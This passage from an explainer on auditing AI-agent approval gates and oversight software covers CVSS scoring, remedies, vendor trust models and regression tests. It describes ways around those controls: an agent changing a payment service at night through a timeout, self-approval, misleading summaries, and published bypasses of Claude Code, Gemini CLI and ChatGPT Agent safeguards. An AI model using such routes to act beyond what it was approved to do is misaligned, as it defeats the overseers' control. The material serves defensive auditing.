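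OpenAI used thresholds similarly before it launched ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with training relevant to biological safety submitted 110 attempted attacks, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the company used the findings to make fixes before launch.

A bar also needs a rule for flaws that combine with other behaviour. In its severity criteria for Windows, Microsoft gives a flaw the higher rating if it can combine with intended behaviour to cause a worse kind of harm. The payment agent can, by design, raise requests at night. Together with the timeout, this lets it change the payment service while everyone is asleep, so the shop should rate the finding on that result.

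### Where CVSS scores fit badly

Many companies rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10. Assessors answer fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether another person has to act, and how much damage follows. The common scale is useful for comparing flaws across thousands of products. But two of the questions cause trouble for oversight software, because CVSS counts a person's involvement and an insider's privileges as obstacles to an attack.

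The table gives CVSS 3.1 scores for the shop's findings, assuming that the attack comes over the network, leaks no data, and seriously damages the accuracy and availability of the payment service.

| Finding | What the assessor has to decide | Score if no | Score if yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-approval | Does the engineer count as a highly privileged user? | 8.1 (High) | 6.5 (Medium) |
| Misleading summary | Does the engineer's click count as a step the attack needs? | 8.1 (High) | 7.3 (High) |
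| Timeout | Does the engineer's absence count as a condition outside the attacker's control? | 8.1 (High) | 6.8 (Medium) |

Self-approval gets a lower score when the engineer has more power, although the two-person rule exists to limit that power. The summary loses points because the engineer has to click, but the problem is that she can't tell what she is clicking on. An assessor might call the timeout hard to exploit because an attacker can't make her fall asleep, even though she sleeps every night.

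A published score has a similar weakness. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has exec allowlist/safeBins policy-runtime mismatch via env -S wrapper interpretation* (2026) describes a check that could interpret some commands differently from the program that ran them. The flaw scored 5.7, or Medium, on the CVSS 4.0 scale. That may be a fair estimate of the direct damage, but the score doesn't reflect that an operator would keep relying on the check even though its results could be wrong. The shop can record CVSS scores to compare its findings with flaws in other software, as long as it uses its own bar to decide the release.

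### Ranking the remedies

Every fix relies on something new. A sensible way to rank remedies is by how much still has to go right once they are in place:

| Remedy, strongest first | Example at the shop | What the shop then relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the capability | The gate can no longer treat silence as permission | The work can wait, or someone else can answer |
| Enforce the limit outside the model | The payment service rejects any time limit above 30 seconds | The limit is right, and no other route avoids it |
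| Narrow the permission | The agent's account can write to one file | Nothing in that file can do unacceptable harm |
| Add a check | A second engineer reviews the change | The reviewer notices the problem |
| Warn the user | A banner tells the engineer to be careful | The engineer reads it, understands it and has something better to do than click |

Claude Code illustrates the difference between a check and an enforced limit. In manual mode, it requires the user's approval before its file tools read or write outside the project folder. Anthropic notes that this is only a permission prompt, so a command the user approves can still write anywhere her account can. She has to turn on the sandbox to limit commands at the operating-system level. A rule that forbids a command matches the command's text as written, while the sandbox's network limits apply however the command is worded.

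The top-ranked remedy isn't always the best choice. An agent with no capabilities would need no oversight, but it couldn't do any work. Some actions, such as refunding a large order, are right in some cases and wrong in others, and for these a check by a person may be the best available remedy.

For the timeout, removing the capability is cheap and takes a day. The shop then relies on a night deputy to answer urgent requests.

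To prevent self-approval, the gate should reject any request where the requester and approver are the same. This assumes that each person has one account. An engineer with both an ordinary account and an administrator's account could use one to approve requests made from the other, so the staff list has to link the accounts.

The proper fix for the summary is a screen that shows the exact request, combined with approval binding, but building it will take six weeks and the release is in three. Until it is ready, the shop will let the agent request only changes short enough for the current screen to show in full. After that, the agent can make longer requests again, and the shop will be assuming that its engineers can understand a 200-line change. Adding the label "The agent wrote this summary" would take an afternoon, but it would give engineers a reason to doubt the summary and no way to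 check it.

The auditors add each new assumption to their list of testable claims.

### The dispute over what counts as a vulnerability

The shop might report similar faults in software that it buys and learn that the maker doesn't regard them as vulnerabilities. OpenClaw has published an unusually detailed account of what it counts as a vulnerability. Its *Security trust model* treats each gateway (the central program that controls an installation) as a single trust boundary, suitable for one operator or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who signs in as an operator is trusted. OpenClaw calls its approvals "guardrails for operator intent, not hostile multi-tenant isolation", which means that they help operators avoid accidents but don't protect operators from each other. In the default set-up for a single operator, commands run without any approval prompt, which OpenClaw describes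 as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

By contrast, OpenClaw's security policy states that the "model/agent is not a trusted principal" and tells readers to assume that hostile text can manipulate it. A reporter therefore has to show not just that somebody manipulated the model, but that the manipulation crossed a real boundary, such as a login, a tool rule, a sandbox or an approval.

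Under these rules, OpenClaw would probably close the self-approval finding, because it involves a trusted operator using her own powers. It would have more reason to accept the timeout finding if an operator had required approval and the action ran without it. The policy also excludes reports that an approved program changed on disk before it ran, unless the reporter shows how someone untrusted could have changed it. An auditor interested in approval binding would still record such a change as a finding.

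OpenClaw has good reasons for its position. It designed the product as a personal assistant, and someone who can edit the assistant's settings already controls it. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines, and an approval prompt that seemed to offer the same protection could lead them to share one. OpenClaw also has no money for bounties, so a clear list of exclusions saves its volunteers' time. It has still fixed faults in approvals. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026) covers a flaw that let a signed-in program settle approval requests even though its owner had never given it that right.

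Anthropic assigns some of the responsibility to users. In an August 2026 version of its security page for Claude Code, it told them, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval" (Anthropic has since revised the page). Its bug bounty policy addresses a mode in which the agent edits project files without asking, after which other software on the machine may run those files. The policy states, "This behavior is the responsibility of the user that enables auto-accept-edits mode". Anthropic can't know what every other program on a customer's computer will do with an edited file, and the customer chose the mode. The bounty also excludes compromises by insiders, so it wouldn't cover a malicious engineer who approved her own request.

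Researchers object that a click isn't always an informed choice. The security company Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) reports that when users of Claude Code accepted a project folder as trusted, they could also be allowing programs specified in the folder's settings to run. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, on the grounds that trusting a folder means consenting to its whole configuration. Adversa AI doesn't contest that boundary but objects that the prompt no longer mentioned these programs. An earlier version had warned about them and let users refuse them while accepting the rest. In automated runs no prompt appears, so nobody gives consent. Anthropic's current security page describes a separate approval prompt for such programs, though some sessions skip it.

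Anthropic is right that software has to treat some decision as final, or it would never stop asking. But Adversa AI has the better argument about responsibility, because a person can take responsibility only for what she had a fair chance to see. The shop's misleading summary fails because it also denies her that chance. Adversa AI has a commercial interest in finding flaws, but anyone can check its claim by comparing the two versions of the prompt.

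The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats security as a responsibility shared by model developers, the organisations that deploy agents, and users. It also acknowledges that security measures can make agents more tiresome to use. Sharing responsibility is reasonable, but each duty still has to be assigned to someone. A vendor's policy determines whether it will fix a fault or pay for the report. If the vendor declines, the deploying organisation keeps the finding in its own register and looks for a remedy it controls, such as a separate installation for the payment team.

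### Repairing one case or the whole design

A local repair closes the route that a tester found. A structural repair removes the assumption that made the route possible.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (July 2026) describes what can happen when a developer patches flaws one at a time. Elad Meged, of the security company Novee, reported several flaws in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on projects hosted on GitHub. Anthropic fixed each one and paid him. But each fix also changed what the software treated as safe, which showed Meged where to look next, and in the final round he could still recover secrets.

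Meged says that each of Anthropic's patches closed the hole he had reported, and he doesn't accuse the company of careless work. The underlying fault was that one part of the software judged an action safe and a later part relied on that judgement in a setting where it no longer held. For example, a command that only reads a file may be harmless until another component publishes the result. Meged's structural remedy is to check trust again when a component uses the result.

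He also criticises paying for each bypass, because it lets a company regard every flaw as closed while the shared cause remains. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 partly addresses this. It offers one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause, and it announces a project to provide "a more holistic fix" for ways around Claude Code's permission prompt for commands. Anthropic warns that it will probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates if the project will fix the flaws they describe. That is sensible as long as somebody keeps the duplicates and tests each one against the finished fix.

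Google's fix for Gemini CLI, its coding agent, came closer to addressing the underlying cause. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026), earlier versions automatically trusted the project folder when run with no person present. In one permissive mode, they also ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands. The flaw scored 10.0 on CVSS, the maximum, because an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by a user. The new version requires explicit trust whether or not a person is present, and it enforces the list in the permissive mode. Meged approves of Google calling the change an update to its trust model.

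Google warned that the repair would stop automated jobs from loading their project settings until someone updated the jobs, and that some might fail silently. The repair also assumes that users whose jobs handle strangers' material will strengthen their set-up before marking the folder as trusted. Users whose jobs handle only trusted material should mark the folder as trusted without this extra work. Both groups end with the same setting, so the software can't detect who did the extra work. An auditor visiting a company that uses Gemini CLI should check what the company did before turning the setting on.

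OpenClaw made a clearer structural repair in April 2026. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) explains that OpenClaw had kept a list of settings that an agent must not change, but developers left some newer settings off it. The repaired version has a short list of settings that the agent may change and rejects changes to all others. If a developer now forgets to list a new setting, the agent can't change it, which is inconvenient but doesn't create a security hole. OpenClaw rated the flaw High even though only the owner's agent could reach it, because its trust model doesn't treat the agent as trusted.

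Local repairs are still useful. The Hacker News' *Claude Code GitHub Action Flaw Let One Malicious Issue Hijack Repositories* (2026) reports that another researcher, RyotaK, told Anthropic about a serious flaw in Claude Code Action in January. Anthropic fixed the core of it within four days and strengthened the software further through the spring. Waiting for a complete redesign would have left customers exposed for months.

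The shop's first repair for the timeout changes one setting from "allow" to "block", and the original test passes. The auditors then try close variants. When they restart the gate while requests are waiting, it releases the whole queue, because the developers had fixed only one of the ways an answer can go missing. After the second repair, the gate releases a change only if it holds a valid recorded approval for that change. Every other state blocks the change, including states nobody has anticipated.

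### The US and UK institutes' work with OpenAI

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two voluntary collaborations in which government testers worked with the company to find and fix problems.

Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) understand the agent's design, and in July 2025 CAISI tested the released product. It found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had signed in. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of receiving the report.

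CAISI first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. The team got through only after combining them with an attack on the agent's instructions, which worked in about half of its attempts. If CAISI had only rated each flaw alone, both might have received low priority. This is a strong reason to have one team test both the model and the ordinary software around it, and to rate findings together.

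Britain's AI Security Institute worked on a different problem, the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models for biological harm. Its access was much deeper than a normal customer's:

- prototypes of the safeguards that OpenAI hadn't released
- versions of the models with some of their restrictions removed
- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse
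- the option to have some protections switched off, so that the testers could examine others separately

From May to August 2025 the two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested them again. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product, others to better enforcement of OpenAI's policies or to further training of the programs that detect misuse. OpenAI does not say how long these fixes took.

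OpenAI reports that, in the institute's view, the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end, and developing an attack that worked against all of them set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration, but OpenAI does not report that CAISI retested the two flaws OpenAI fixed in a day. Without a reported retest, those fixes leave the same doubt as the unverified fixes after the audit of OpenAI's monitoring.

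### Regression tests and reasons for a new audit

A retest shows that a fix works on the day of the test, whereas developers rerun a regression test after every later change to check that an old fault hasn't returned. Such a test can catch changes like the one to Claude Code's folder prompt. If an automatic test had checked that the prompt names every program it will permit, the shorter wording would have failed, and somebody would have had to defend it before release.

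The shop turns each finding into a set of related tests. For the timeout, it lists five kinds of request and four reasons an answer might fail to arrive: the waiting period ends, the network fails, the gate restarts, or the queue fills up. Nothing should run in any of the 20 combinations. The auditors' original test covered one of them, but a computer can run all 20 in minutes before every release. The suite should also include properly approved requests that must go through.

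Tests of this kind catch old faults in a familiar system, but when the system changes, the auditors need to revisit the map. Trail of Bits recommends updating it for any new component, trust zone, kind of actor or connection across a trust boundary, and documenting the security implications of any significant design change before developers merge it.

For oversight software, the shop adds to its list a new model for the agent or the automated approver, any change to the approver's rules, and any permission that lets the agent spend money or contact customers. A vendor's update also counts, even if the shop didn't ask for it. According to Google's advisory, customers who had locked Gemini CLI to a particular version had to upgrade it themselves, so the auditors should check the version that is running, not the latest one on the vendor's website.

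A new audit can cover only what a change affects. If the shop adds approvals by phone, for example, the auditors test only the new connections and the old claims that depend on them.

### Deciding whether to release

The Secure Software Development Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in its current form in 2022, recommends starting review well before this point. An organisation should define its criteria for security checks early. Qualified people who weren't involved in the design, or automated tools, should check the design against its security requirements and known risks. Developers should then review the code and test the running program. After finding a vulnerability, they should look for its root cause and for similar faults elsewhere. The framework doesn't prescribe how to carry out these practices and isn't specific to AI agents. A hostile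 audit fits into the design review and the testing, and a bug bar is one way to set the criteria.

If the shop had asked for the audit in the last week, it could only have delayed the release or lowered its standards. With three weeks left, it has time to make fixes. The timeout repair passes all 20 tests. The gate blocks self-approval, including through the agent, and the staff list now links each person's accounts. The agent can't request a change that is too long for the present screen. The fixes for all three findings have passed their retests, so the release can go ahead, with the new screen to follow.

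Some risk remains, and the shop writes it down. Trail of Bits advises clients to document how they dealt with each risk and why they chose that remedy, or why they accepted the risk as it was. For a risk that they can't reduce, they should also prepare a response in case it happens. One entry reads:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What can still go wrong? | Two engineers could agree to approve a harmful change |
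| Why accept it? | A third approver would delay urgent repairs, and the shop has only five engineers |
| What limits the damage? | The payment service restores the old setting if payments start to fail |
| Who accepts it? | The shop's owner, for six months |
| What would reopen the question? | A dispute among the engineers, or a new permission for the agent |

The owner signs this entry because she would bear the loss. The manager who promised the release date shouldn't sign it, since she has the most to gain from calling the risk small. Without the six-month limit, an exception that made sense for five engineers could still be in force when there are fifty and nobody remembers the reason.

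### Audit laws and the White House accord

New rules on AI audits may not lead to hostile audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers from 2028, but an independent auditor could do only a compliance audit, confirming that a company has a monitor and follows its written safety plan. A hostile audit of oversight software would also have to test the controls by attacking them, and its scope would have to include the software that oversees the company's own agents.

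California's approach is a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help companies find auditors and make auditors easier to hold to account, but being listed doesn't determine what an auditor tests.

The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, comes closer in subject. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Oversight software is an internal control in the ordinary sense, so an external auditor could well examine it. But the accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, so how deeply the auditor examines the software depends on what each company agrees with its auditor. A business like the shop, which uses agents but didn't sign, has to require the attack on its approval gate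 in a contract of its own.
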